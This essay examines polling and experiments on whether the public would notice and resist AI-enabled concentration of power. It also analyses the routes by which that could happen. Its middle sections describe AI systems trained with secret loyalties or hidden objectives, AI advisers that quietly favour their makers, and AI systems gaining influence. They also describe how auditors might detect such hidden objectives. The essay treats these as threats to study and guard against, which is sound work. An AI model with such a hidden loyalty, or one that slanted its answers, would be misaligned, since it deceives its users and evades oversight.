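Polls show widespread unease about who controls technology. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) and the Fox News poll concern large technology companies in general. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* covers a poll about these companies' influence on AI policy, and CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* covers one about their motives. Clearer Thinking came closest to asking about AI-enabled power concentration.

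| Source | Sample and date | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 1,275 adults, July 2026 | Do Big Tech companies have too much power? | 71% too much, 2% too little |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, June 2026 | Is Big Tech or big government the greater threat to the country's future? | 52% Big Tech, 47% big government |
| Common Dreams | 2,257 likely voters, late 2025 | Do large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy? | 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed |
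| CBS News | 2,064 adults, May 2026 | Why do AI companies encourage people to use AI? | Large majorities saw gaining more power as a motive |
| Travis M. | 403 people, October 2025 | How concerned are you that a few people, companies or governments could control society by monopolising advanced AI? | 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 4 |

Opinion has also changed considerably. In a 2019 Fox News poll, only 35% of voters said Big Tech was a greater threat than big government, while 58% said the reverse. The change isn't due to different wording, since the poll repeated the same question. But "Big Tech" also covers online shopping, search and social media, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change is due to AI.

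Two of the polls' sponsors wanted a particular result. The Little Tech Association, which commissioned the poll in Axios, represents smaller companies that compete with the tech giants, and Demand Progress, which paid for the poll on AI policy, is a campaign group. Demand Progress also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and respondents tend to agree with statements they haven't thought much about.

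The Clearer Thinking study asked a small sample of online volunteers to rate 16 concerns about AI, including concentration of power. A comment on *What concerns people about AI*, a forum post about the study, gives the five highest average ratings: 3.2 for misinformation, 3.11 for scams, 3.05 for authoritarian control, 2.80 for job loss and 2.74 for concentration of power. The last two are too close to tell apart statistically. Authoritarian control ranked above job loss, which is evidence against the idea that people find threats to freedom too abstract to worry about.

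Authoritarian control may have scored higher than concentration of power because the researchers described it as surveillance, manipulation and the suppression of freedoms, which are things someone does to people, while they described concentration of power as a state of affairs. Surveillance was also among the most common fears in a much larger survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 by the AI developer Anthropic (2026). People may therefore react more to what someone could do with concentrated power than to the concentration itself.

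A high rating for one concern may also reflect general worry about AI more than that particular concern. In the Clearer Thinking study, a general tendency to worry about AI accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Someone who distrusts AI can rate all 16 concerns highly without having thought about who controls it.

Meeting a demand shared by a clear majority may still not stop power from becoming concentrated. In the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. AI that obeyed only the executives in the Apex scenario would meet this demand, because the executives are human.

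People who fear concentrated power also have to decide who should limit it, and many trust neither the government nor AI companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI and 20% trusted the federal government, compared with 43% for independent experts. Weakening the companies would often mean strengthening the government, so distrust of both could keep people from acting even if they understood the danger.

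### How much priority do they give it?

It is easy to agree with a pollster, so it helps to see what people bring up without a list of answers. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI in spring 2026. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. When Fox News asked voters for their feelings about AI, 5% mentioned threats to jobs and 3% mentioned the potential for abuse. No category in its published summary was about concentrated power.

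But only 1% of voters in the Fox News poll mentioned stopping data centres, although 67% opposed one in their area. People who rarely raise a worry unprompted can still strongly oppose a specific proposal when they face one. Their silence about concentrated power is therefore weak evidence that they would accept it.

Surveys differ on how highly the public ranks AI as a whole among its concerns. In the five-country survey of June 2025, respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a later survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much priorities have changed.

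Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn from 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity, did worst.

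None of the 18 messages had concentrated power as its theme, so it is uncertain how such a message would score. The result for inequality, the nearest theme, is discouraging. The result for extinction is less relevant because the researchers attribute it partly to people's reluctance to think about death, which isn't a problem for messages about losing political power. They also argue that people have trouble relating to dangers they have never experienced, which could apply to both extinction and concentrated power. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the highest-ranked ones may not persuade many people to act.

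Concern about jobs may produce less political action than its ranking suggests. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw a political solution, and often thought retraining was up to them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks on his route and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". This suggests that a concrete, personal harm can also fail to mobilize people when they see no way to act.

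Work may nevertheless be where ordinary people notice a shift in power, since most will have a boss but few will ever deal with the head of an AI company. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was moving power and control from workers to companies and employers.

Experts rank concentrated power near the top of their concerns, though without much consensus. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks that worried them most for the next five years. The centralisation of power came second out of 24, but only 23.5% chose it. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 55% of a European expert panel named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, more than named disinformation or economic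 disruption such as job losses. Public surveys often leave it out, so the size of the gap between experts and the public is unknown. The October 2026 poll, for example, reports opinions on hacking, job losses, dependence on AI, inequality and extinction, but not on who controls AI.

### Has anyone acted against concentrated power?

Election spending by AI companies has come closest to turning this concern into votes. In the Iowa, Michigan and Ohio poll reported by Common Dreams, about 85% of more than 3,000 likely voters were concerned about AI companies and executives spending money to influence the midterms. About three-quarters of voters, and around three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who benefited from such spending. A group advocating AI regulation co-sponsored the poll, and voters who say this may still choose such a candidate over a rival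 they dislike. The November 2026 elections will be a better test.

A 2025 fight over state laws concerned power more directly. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have removed one of the few limits on AI companies. The Senate rejected the proposal. When a similar bill followed, 61% of Democratic voters and 68% of independents told Demand Progress they would be less likely to support a Democrat who backed it.

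However, campaigners linked this abstract dispute about who may make the rules to known victims. A Demand Progress spokesperson said voters were angry about AI "telling teens to commit suicide" and wanted their leaders to fight back. This may be an effective way to defend a check on power, but it makes it impossible to tell how many people would have cared about the check alone.

#### The dispute over military use

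The public response to Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 may be a better example of a reaction to concentrated power. Anthropic refused to let the department use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and some switched to Anthropic's Claude.

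The boycott had no identified victim, and its supporters reacted before they could know whether any surveillance would take place. Mass surveillance is a means of controlling a population, so the boycott counts against the claim that people ignore threats to freedom until someone gets hurt. But some supporters may have cared more about weapons or disliked the government for other reasons. They also had a public quarrel between well-known parties to react to, and could take part in a few minutes by cancelling one subscription and buying another.

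Their protest was against what a government might do with AI. It did nothing to spread control of AI more widely, because customers who left OpenAI for Anthropic moved their money from one leading AI company to another. A boycott can reward a company for accepting limits, but it works less well against the power that all the leading companies share, because users would have to give up the best products.

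#### The letter from AI employees

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. As its title indicates, it was about how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. Slower development could give the public more time to notice a shift in power, but it would leave the same companies in charge. The letter therefore shouldn't count as a reaction to power concentration unless that was one of the signatories' reasons for signing.

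The signatories also differ from the general public in that they know things outsiders don't and their employers need them. Their position is therefore closer to the Israeli reservists' than to that of the people marching in the streets. Many outsiders agree with them about the speed of AI development. In the Associated Press poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites a Politico survey in which 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing.

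### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

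The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, those who had read them rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been due to chance.

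There is therefore fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries about AI, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the experiments don't show how talk of catastrophe affects institutions, including what they fund and regulate. A legislature has limited time, so a debate about extinction could displace one about monopolies even if voters still worried about both. Hoes and Gilardi highlight bias, misinformation and job losses as people's main concerns, so the result may not extend to concentrated power.

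### How distant do AI risks feel?

Researchers have little direct evidence on how psychologically distant AI risks seem to people, and even less on AI-enabled power concentration. Hoes and Gilardi measured one dimension of this distance, likelihood. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate harms to occur within ten years, but judged their potential impact to be about the same. In construal-level terms, existential risks seemed more distant but no less serious.

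Other surveys suggest that people feel somewhat socially distant from AI's effects, seeing AI as a bigger problem for society than for themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. The gap was smaller in the October 2026 poll, where 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. These questions didn't mention power, and someone can expect AI to harm others more without feeling remote from the problem.

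Researchers have measured more directly how distant other policy risks feel. The simulations in *The As-If Machine* made cuts to science funding feel 0.36 standard deviations closer than an expert-written text did, and attacks on satellites 0.38 closer. Attitudes to policy changed by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, so similar changes in distance went with very different changes in opinion. These results don't show how people would respond to a simulation of life under the Apex council.

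More detail about AI risks doesn't reliably raise concern either. Clearer Thinking gave half of its participants a short definition of each risk and the other half a longer description with examples. For concentration of power, the longer description included a hypothetical company with a billion AI workers that would do whatever the company wanted. Across all 16 risks, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a 0-to-4 scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

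## Which routes to concentrated power through AI would the public see?

A survey question about the concentration of power covers processes that would look very different to the people living through them. They would notice drones around parliament, but they might learn only from a chart, if at all, that their government had gradually come to depend on taxes from AI companies.

Of three 2025 works on these processes, Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile covers all the processes. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power.

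### Coups with automated forces

An ordinary coup can succeed with very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Such small groups can win because the rest of the army stays out of it. Other soldiers may fear bloodshed, believe that the coup is popular or not understand what is happening until it is too late. They face the same coordination problem that Weingast describes among citizens.

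With AI, plotters might not need even ten soldiers. Officials could have military AI systems trained to obey the head of government personally rather than the law. A company or foreign state with far better hackers could take over or disable many systems at once. The public could then identify a culprit, a date and probably victims, but would have very little time to react. In Seoul, soldiers' reluctance helped give legislators time to vote down martial law, and machines that obeyed one person would remove that source of delay.

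People would have much longer to object to the decision about whom the machines obey, but that decision is a groundwork action that might be hidden in a classified contract or a set of training instructions. According to the profile, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030. The public might see such weapons without knowing who could command them.

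An elected leader could also avoid any single dramatic event by exceeding his powers a little at a time. Hadshar calls the line between democratic backsliding and a coup by the executive "blurry and political". Automated forces might never fire a shot in such a gradual takeover, because their existence alone would make resistance look hopeless.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to do its job while furthering the aims of one person or a small group. It could pass this loyalty on to later generations of AI, until secretly loyal systems worked throughout the government and the army. The public would have nothing to react to until somebody discovered the loyalty.

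Researchers have already trained AI systems with hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Auditors may be able to catch more advanced ones by testing a system in a wide range of situations, examining its internal workings and searching its training data for signs that someone tried to instil a loyalty. But a company can refuse them access, and if it is far ahead of everyone else, outsiders may lack AI good enough to find hidden objectives in its systems. Detection depends much more on a few specialists than on how alert the public is.

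Discovery would give the public a betrayal to react to, a date on which it came to light and perhaps records showing who was responsible. People who had ignored warnings about AI and power might react strongly to proof that a company's chief executive controlled their army's AI systems.

### Wealth that outgrows the state

The world spends roughly half of its output, about $50 trillion a year, on human labour, and Hadshar suggests that a similar share could eventually pay for AI that does the same work. If one company took in a tenth of that, its revenue would be about seven times Walmart's, which the profile gives as the largest of any company. With that much money, a company could sway governments or work around them without breaking any law.

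In the extreme case, one country or company becomes far richer than everyone else combined. Suppose it starts with half of world output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its share would reach 76% after five years, 91% after ten and 99% after twenty, and no single year would stand out as the one when everyone else lost. 80,000 Hours lists several obstacles to this. The country or company would need more than half of world output to begin with. It would also have to give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept the risk that a faction inside it might later do the same to the others.

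Most of this would happen in public, since companies publish accounts and everyone knows who runs them. But it might not break any laws. Customers who choose a better product are not victims in any ordinary sense, and the rest of the population could be getting richer too, only more slowly.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government's dependence on its people may do even more than voting to make it serve them. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Workers now receive about 60% of US GDP. If AI did most of the work, much of that income would go to the owners of AI, and governments would tax those owners instead of workers.

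The paper compares such governments to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. A ruler who doesn't need to tax his people has less reason to listen to them, and he can spend the money on keeping the elite and the army loyal.

The public might welcome many of the steps towards concentrated power. Services might improve and crime might fall. If people lost their wages, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them. When the payments began, citizens would notice the extra money more than their loss of bargaining power.

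There would be good records of this trend. Statisticians already publish figures on wages and tax revenue, and the paper proposes others, such as AI's share of GDP and its role in making policy. But the paper notes that there is often no reference point for judging how well a society still serves its people. People could see labour's share of income fall from 60% to 40% on a chart and not know at which point to protest.

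### Control over what people learn

Hadshar lists several things that could keep people from understanding what is happening. AI developers may keep their work secret, and AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody thought about how their training might skew them. People with the best AI could also run a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress. She allows that such campaigns may be weak, because people may already be good at resisting manipulation.

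Bias in an AI adviser would be hard to document. Critics can cite a misleading newspaper article, but an AI adviser may give everyone a different answer. Critics would have to collect and compare thousands of private conversations to show a pattern, and a small slant could pass for ordinary error.

Companies have done something similar without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. The paper also describes interference that nobody directs. Societies learned slowly and painfully how to handle spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and AI could create new hazards faster than people learn to recognise them.

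### The routes side by side

The answers in this table are analysis and not findings. They follow from the descriptions of the routes, and no experiment has tested them.

| Route | Victim | Culprit | Datable event | Lasting record | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coup | Ousted officials and anyone who resists | Obvious, unless hackers hide who they are | Yes, except when a leader moves step by step | Good for the coup, poor for secret preparations | Hours once it starts, perhaps years before |
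| Secret loyalties | None that anyone knows of before discovery | Hidden | Only discovery or use | Training data, probably in the company's hands | None until discovery |
| Wealth that outgrows the state | Unclear, perhaps workers and rival firms | Well-known owners, who may have done nothing illegal | Perhaps a merger | Good: accounts and market shares | Probably years |
| Governments that don't need citizens | Everyone, but thinly | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps a new tax or payment | Good: wage and tax statistics | Probably years, with shrinking leverage |
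| Control over what people learn | People who don't know that someone is misleading them | Hard to prove | None without a leak | Poor: answers differ between users | Unknown |

### Does anyone have to intend it?

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about people who use AI to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how power could shift without anyone trying to take it. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, ministries to work more efficiently and states to match their rivals, and those that hold back lose ground. AI systems, rather than any human group, could even end up with the influence. 80,000 Hours treats the two accounts as overlapping. Under Hadshar's definition of power concentration, some humans remain in charge, but she thinks that in many scenarios both a few people and AI systems would gain power.

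What the public could see depends partly on whether anyone intends to concentrate power. If someone does, the plot can leak and people have somebody to blame, but the plotters also have good reasons to lie. If power concentrates without anyone intending it, there is no plot to uncover, but there may also be nobody falsifying the figures.

The pessimistic psychological argument therefore fits the unintended routes best, since the facts would be available and people might ignore them because they saw nothing to be angry about. It fits a conspiracy much less well, since people would fail to react to a secret loyalty because they didn't know about it, not because they didn't care.

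An unintended concentration of power could also become deliberate. A president who never planned to seize power might discover that his government no longer needs citizens to pay taxes or serve as soldiers, and then decide to stop holding fair elections. The public would then have a clear event to react to, but it would have lost much of its leverage years earlier.

### How an alert public could still lose

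Even if everyone cared deeply about their freedom and acted as soon as they learned of a threat, they could still fail to stop it if the facts were hidden, if someone steered what they learned, or if their protests no longer had any force. We can't learn much about these failures from the experiments on democratic backsliding, because participants got accurate information and risked nothing by objecting.

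To learn whether a secret loyalty in an AI system would stay hidden, researchers need to test the auditors who would look for it. One team could plant secret loyalties in AI systems, and another could search for them with as much access as a real auditor would have. The share of loyalties the second team missed would be better evidence about this route than any survey of public concern.

Testing whether people notice steered information would require a different experiment. Researchers could give some people an AI adviser that quietly favours its maker and others an honest one, ask both groups about a merger or a law, and see whether users of the biased adviser noticed the bias. Participants would also need to be free to consult other sources, because a biased adviser may have little effect on someone who also reads newspapers and debates the issue with relatives.

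Protest could become less effective if governments relied less on taxing people's work and spending. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from these taxes, and a tenth of the population stops working and paying them. The government loses 8% of its revenue. If these taxes provide only 10% of its revenue and AI companies provide most of the rest, the same strike costs it 1%. Comparing how governments with and without oil revenue respond to strikes would give some evidence of whether this weakens protest, although oil states differ from others in many ways.

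Elections might remain effective for longer than strikes, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But 80,000 Hours suggests AI could change things so quickly that elections every few years would have little influence.

People may be silent because they don't care, they don't know, someone has reassured them or they have concluded that protest is useless. These cases would look much the same from the outside, so silence alone is weak evidence for the psychological argument.

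### What could set people off?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. One of his main targets is *Gradual Disempowerment*. He says such scenarios describe feedback that makes a society's loss of control worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down, such as people getting angry and organising. He finds it implausible that a society would move towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

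Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines. Both show that people can react strongly to machines that threaten their livelihoods. But he acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, so they are poor evidence that a reaction would succeed. He uses historical cases to illustrate what could happen, not to predict it.

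#### Job losses

Jedlička expects workers who lose their jobs to AI to resist more effectively than earlier generations did, because many of them are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. Writers' unions in the United States have already gone on strike for protection against AI. He adds that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. A company that blames AI for its own bad decisions could help start a movement against AI companies.

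But job losses could come too late for workers to resist effectively. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. Workers would have the most leverage while their pay was rising, when they had the least reason to use it. Even a successful movement might settle for a guaranteed income, which would help people pay their bills but leave them dependent on whoever provided it.

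AI could also give some people a reason to defend the industry. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and who would support the industry against its opponents. Other citizens, as well as a few executives, might then oppose a movement of laid-off workers.

#### Reacting in advance

People may react before they lose their jobs. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation that extremely advanced AI is coming, whether or not it ever arrives. If he is right, a distant threat could provoke a stronger reaction than the pessimistic argument implies.

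But a bank run spreads because each customer gains by withdrawing early. Someone who protests early against concentrated power bears the burden herself and shares any benefit with everyone, so a bank run is a better comparison for panic than for collective action. Anticipation could also make matters worse. Hadshar warns that if people think everyone else is trying to gain control, some may try to seize power first.

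Jedlička also doubts that the same process would happen everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. People in one country could then see what had gone wrong in another while they still had time to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, however, that countries which protect their citizens' influence may have to give up some of the economic benefits of AI, and could fall behind countries that don't.

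#### Executives and rival elites

Well-known executives give the public someone to blame, which helps most when their power comes from wealth. But the studies of punishment don't show that people reliably get angrier at someone they recognize, and admirers of a successful founder may take his side.

Other powerful people could be a more effective obstacle. 80,000 Hours points out that most of them would also lose if one small group made all the important decisions. Because they are few and have a great deal at stake, Olson's collective action problem is much less serious for them than for ordinary citizens. They can also pay for their own lawyers, newspapers and experts. Hadshar expects people to fight hard for their power if they can tell what is going on, and this applies to elites as well as voters. Her condition accounts for hidden facts and steered information, but not for people losing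 the force they would need to resist.

Elites can lose power even when they have a lot at stake. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Rival elites may also want the power for themselves. Officials who place a dangerous AI company under government control could end its power grab but make one of their own easier.

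#### Whistleblowers

A single employee with documents could expose a secret loyalty and cause a sudden scandal. Large secret projects are vulnerable to such leaks because they need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

AI could remove much of this protection by doing the work of the people who might talk. If each insider had a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, independently of the others, a plot with 500 insiders would almost certainly leak within the year, while a plot with ten would have about a 10% chance of leaking. Whistleblowers also need a secret to reveal. If a company simply grew richer than the government, an employee could tell the public little that wasn't already in the company's accounts.

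## Can such a threat be made easier to see and act on?

A remedy works only if it addresses the stage at which the public response fails. Someone who already fears a law but expects nobody else to protest gains little from a lesson on how dictatorships begin. Even a very alert public can't react to an AI system's secret loyalty until someone reveals it. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring AI companies to disclose what their systems can do and how the companies use them, protecting whistleblowers, and giving Congress and auditors access to the best systems. Stories, simulations and agreed limits can help only with facts that are already public.

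### Stories about how regimes rise and weaken

In *Cracks in the System*, Orosz, Salamon and colleagues tested whether a short online lesson could make people more alert to authoritarian politics. They randomly assigned 1,175 Hungarian adults to one of three groups. The first read testimonies and expert comments about how a government can gradually gain control through small legal steps, appointments of loyalists and subtle intimidation. The second read about signs that an authoritarian regime is weakening, such as elite defections, public ridicule and propaganda that people no longer believe. The third, a control group, read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main idea as if to a younger person.

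Participants rated five statements typical of authoritarian leaders, such as "Independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests." They also judged which of 20 events were signs that an authoritarian system was in trouble, and gave their views on a real 2025 bill to restrict foreign-funded civil society groups and independent media. The table shows each group's difference from the control group in standard deviations. A dagger (†) marks statistically significant differences.

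| Outcome | Erosion stories | Weakening stories |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the authoritarian statements | −0.10 | −0.29† |
| How authoritarian the statements sounded | 0.15 | 0.27† |
| Concern about authoritarianism | 0.10 | 0.29† |
| Moral outrage | 0.17† | 0.32† |
| Perceived threat to democracy | 0.13 | 0.30† |
| Recognition of signs of weakness | 0.03 | 0.28† |
| Agreement with the bill | −0.03 | −0.13 |
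| Negative emotions towards the government | 0.18† | 0.27† |
| Positive emotions towards civil society groups | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The researchers had predicted that the erosion stories would do more to make people recognise authoritarian statements, but the stories about weakness did better. Their effects were still modest. With a difference of 0.30, a random member of the group given the weakness stories would see a greater threat to democracy than a random member of the control group about 58% of the time. Neither kind of story detectably changed support for the bill, although both made people feel more negative towards the government that proposed it.

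Orosz and colleagues suggest that Hungarians had already heard a great deal about erosion after more than a decade of it, and that hearing more without seeing a way out may have left them resigned. They tested neither explanation, and the first wouldn't apply to AI-enabled power concentration, which is new to most people. The study may also have missed a small effect of the erosion stories, since nearly all the differences went in the expected direction and the groups averaged only about 390 people.

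The study also applies construal-level theory in the opposite direction from the pessimistic argument. Orosz and colleagues think people see everyday politics too concretely, one event at a time, and so miss the pattern. They designed the erosion stories to give readers more distance. The weak results give this idea little support, but they don't support bringing the threat closer either.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment can't distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. All five statements were authoritarian, so participants had no harmless ones to judge. The measure of recognising weakness averaged participants' ratings of seven genuine signs but left out their ratings of the 13 decoys. Someone who had become suspicious of everything would therefore have scored as well as someone who had learned to tell the difference. The researchers also measured everything immediately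 after the lesson and didn't observe any political action.

On the other hand, the lessons worked about equally well on supporters and opponents of the government, with one exception that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a warning would be much less useful if only the opposition believed it.

### Drifting towards danger

*Dodging the autocratic bullet* (Abels, Huttunen and colleagues, 2024) compares democracies to nuclear plants and oil rigs to explain why warnings often fail. It uses the drift-to-danger model, which Rasmussen developed in 1997 to explain industrial accidents. Suppose a factory increases its workload without hiring anyone. Employees skip some safety checks to keep up, and nothing bad happens because other safeguards catch the mistakes. Skipping checks becomes normal, the remaining safeguards wear down, and eventually several fail together. Before the space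 shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had found damaged booster seals after earlier shuttle flights, none of which had ended in disaster.

In a democracy, the safeguards are courts, parliaments, newspapers, laws and unwritten norms. When a politician breaks a norm and the other safeguards contain the damage, citizens see no harm, so the next violation looks more acceptable. Nobody can tell in advance which violation the safeguards will fail to contain. Rasmussen also criticised systems with many safeguards but nobody watching over all of them, and Abels and colleagues see the same gap in democracies.

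In this model, people may fail to react because every earlier step really did turn out to be harmless for them, which is a different explanation from psychological distance. Abels and colleagues support the model with "near misses", in which a democracy deteriorated or came under threat and then recovered, including Finland in 1930 and Spain in 1981. They found political elites violating norms in every case. But they acknowledge that the model is "not testable in itself", and cases chosen because democracy survived can't show how often a drift ends in recovery.

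If people underreact to a threat because they have never experienced it, one remedy is to simulate it. About 600,000 people live in the area most at risk from Mount Vesuvius, and neither expert warnings nor money has persuaded them to leave. The last violent eruption was in 1944, so most of them have never experienced one. Abels and colleagues propose games, virtual reality and museum exhibits that simulate life under an autocracy. They cite a study in which people who used an interactive simulation of the risks of COVID-19 vaccination were more likely to get vaccinated than people who read the same information.

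That result may not carry over to resisting a government, however, because a person can get vaccinated without anyone else's help. Simulations of policy risks have changed how distant the risks feel more reliably than they have changed attitudes, and making climate change feel closer slightly increased belief without increasing effort. Simulations therefore seem more likely to help people notice a threat than to get them to act on it.

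Other remedies in the article address later stages. In one study, asking people when, where and how they would vote raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points in households with one eligible voter, but lowered it by 1.5 points in larger households. Such questions could help people who already want to remove a government but might not get round to voting. Abels and colleagues also support an independent body to assess the state of democracy, which could partly fill the gap Rasmussen described. For AI, such a body could track military contracts, market shares and audit results together, since each might look harmless alone.

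### When one person's story would mislead

Campaigners often try to win sympathy by describing one person whom a policy has harmed. The replications give little reason to expect this to create much extra sympathy. Naming a person might still attract news coverage, and a case can help explain how something works. The Hungarian study doesn't test whether personal stories help, because all three groups read one and only the subject differed.

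A story about AI and power would be most useful if one person's experience showed how the power works. Suppose an official loses her job after refusing to let an AI company evaluate its own systems. Her case shows who can overrule whom, and reinstating her without restoring independent evaluation would obviously leave the problem in place.

By contrast, a story about a laid-off accountant could lead people to demand retraining or a guaranteed income, which might help him without changing who controls AI. Campaigners would mislead people if they presented his story as a case of concentrated power. They can test a story by asking whether the danger would remain if the person in it were fully compensated. If it would, they need to explain that danger separately.

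A story would also mislead if campaigners implied that a rare harm was typical or that a predicted harm had already happened. In the Apex scenario, the economy triples but unemployment rises, so a true story about one citizen could make the council look good or bad, depending on whom campaigners chose. Campaigners would do better to describe the decision that citizens can no longer make.

### Limits agreed in advance

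People who are already worried but doubt that others will act need a shared signal more than another story. A published list of acts that would count as a seizure of power could provide that signal by getting rival groups to agree on clear limits before a crisis begins. The list also turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, as records of whether a lake froze did for rising temperatures.

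American activists tried this before the 2020 presidential election. *Hold the Line* (Merriman, Asthana and colleagues, 2020) is a guide to defending the election for both newcomers and experienced activists. An outline on the website Portside urges readers to learn the red lines that President Trump and other officials might cross between election day and the inauguration, and to have a strategy ready. Power changed hands on schedule in January 2021, but courts had also rejected attempts to overturn the result, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the guide made a difference.

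Lists differ in how early they call for a response. The advocacy group Protect Democracy included threats to defy an act of Congress among the things candidates should not do. That gives an early warning, but people may disagree about whether a remark was a threat. The website Red Lines treats democracy as having failed only when someone has clearly crossed at least two limits and nobody has corrected this for "an extended period". It doesn't count the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, because the attempt to keep the losing president in office failed. This standard should produce few false alarms, but it might be met too late for citizens to act, and "an extended period" is imprecise.

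A useful list for AI would need limits that people can check and that apply while resistance still works. It could rule out military AI that obeys one official personally, or government use of AI systems that independent auditors can't examine. It could also bar any single owner from controlling more than half of a country's AI computing power. Suppose a company's share rises from 38% by four points a year. No year's increase stands out on its own, but the company would cross the limit in the fourth year, when its share goes from 50% to 54%. The Apex merger would have crossed it in a single day by creating an owner with 60%.

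These limits are only illustrations, and the company could stop at 49% or control more through partners. Someone would also have to measure the shares. Even a well-written list won't help people coordinate if few of them read it, so whoever writes it would need public commitments from rival parties, unions and other organisations that can mobilise people.

### A contract dispute with a deadline

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how stating a limit can turn a slow negotiation into an event with a specific date. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called surveillance of people in the US and autonomous weapons two "bright red lines", according to the digital rights group EFF. But he also wrote of handling them with "extreme care", so the lines were less absolute than they sound.

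Anthropic and the department had been talking privately for months. Fortune (2026) reports that officials then threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply chain risk, a term they normally use for foreign adversaries. They set a deadline of Friday 27 February. Common Dreams reports that the department denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

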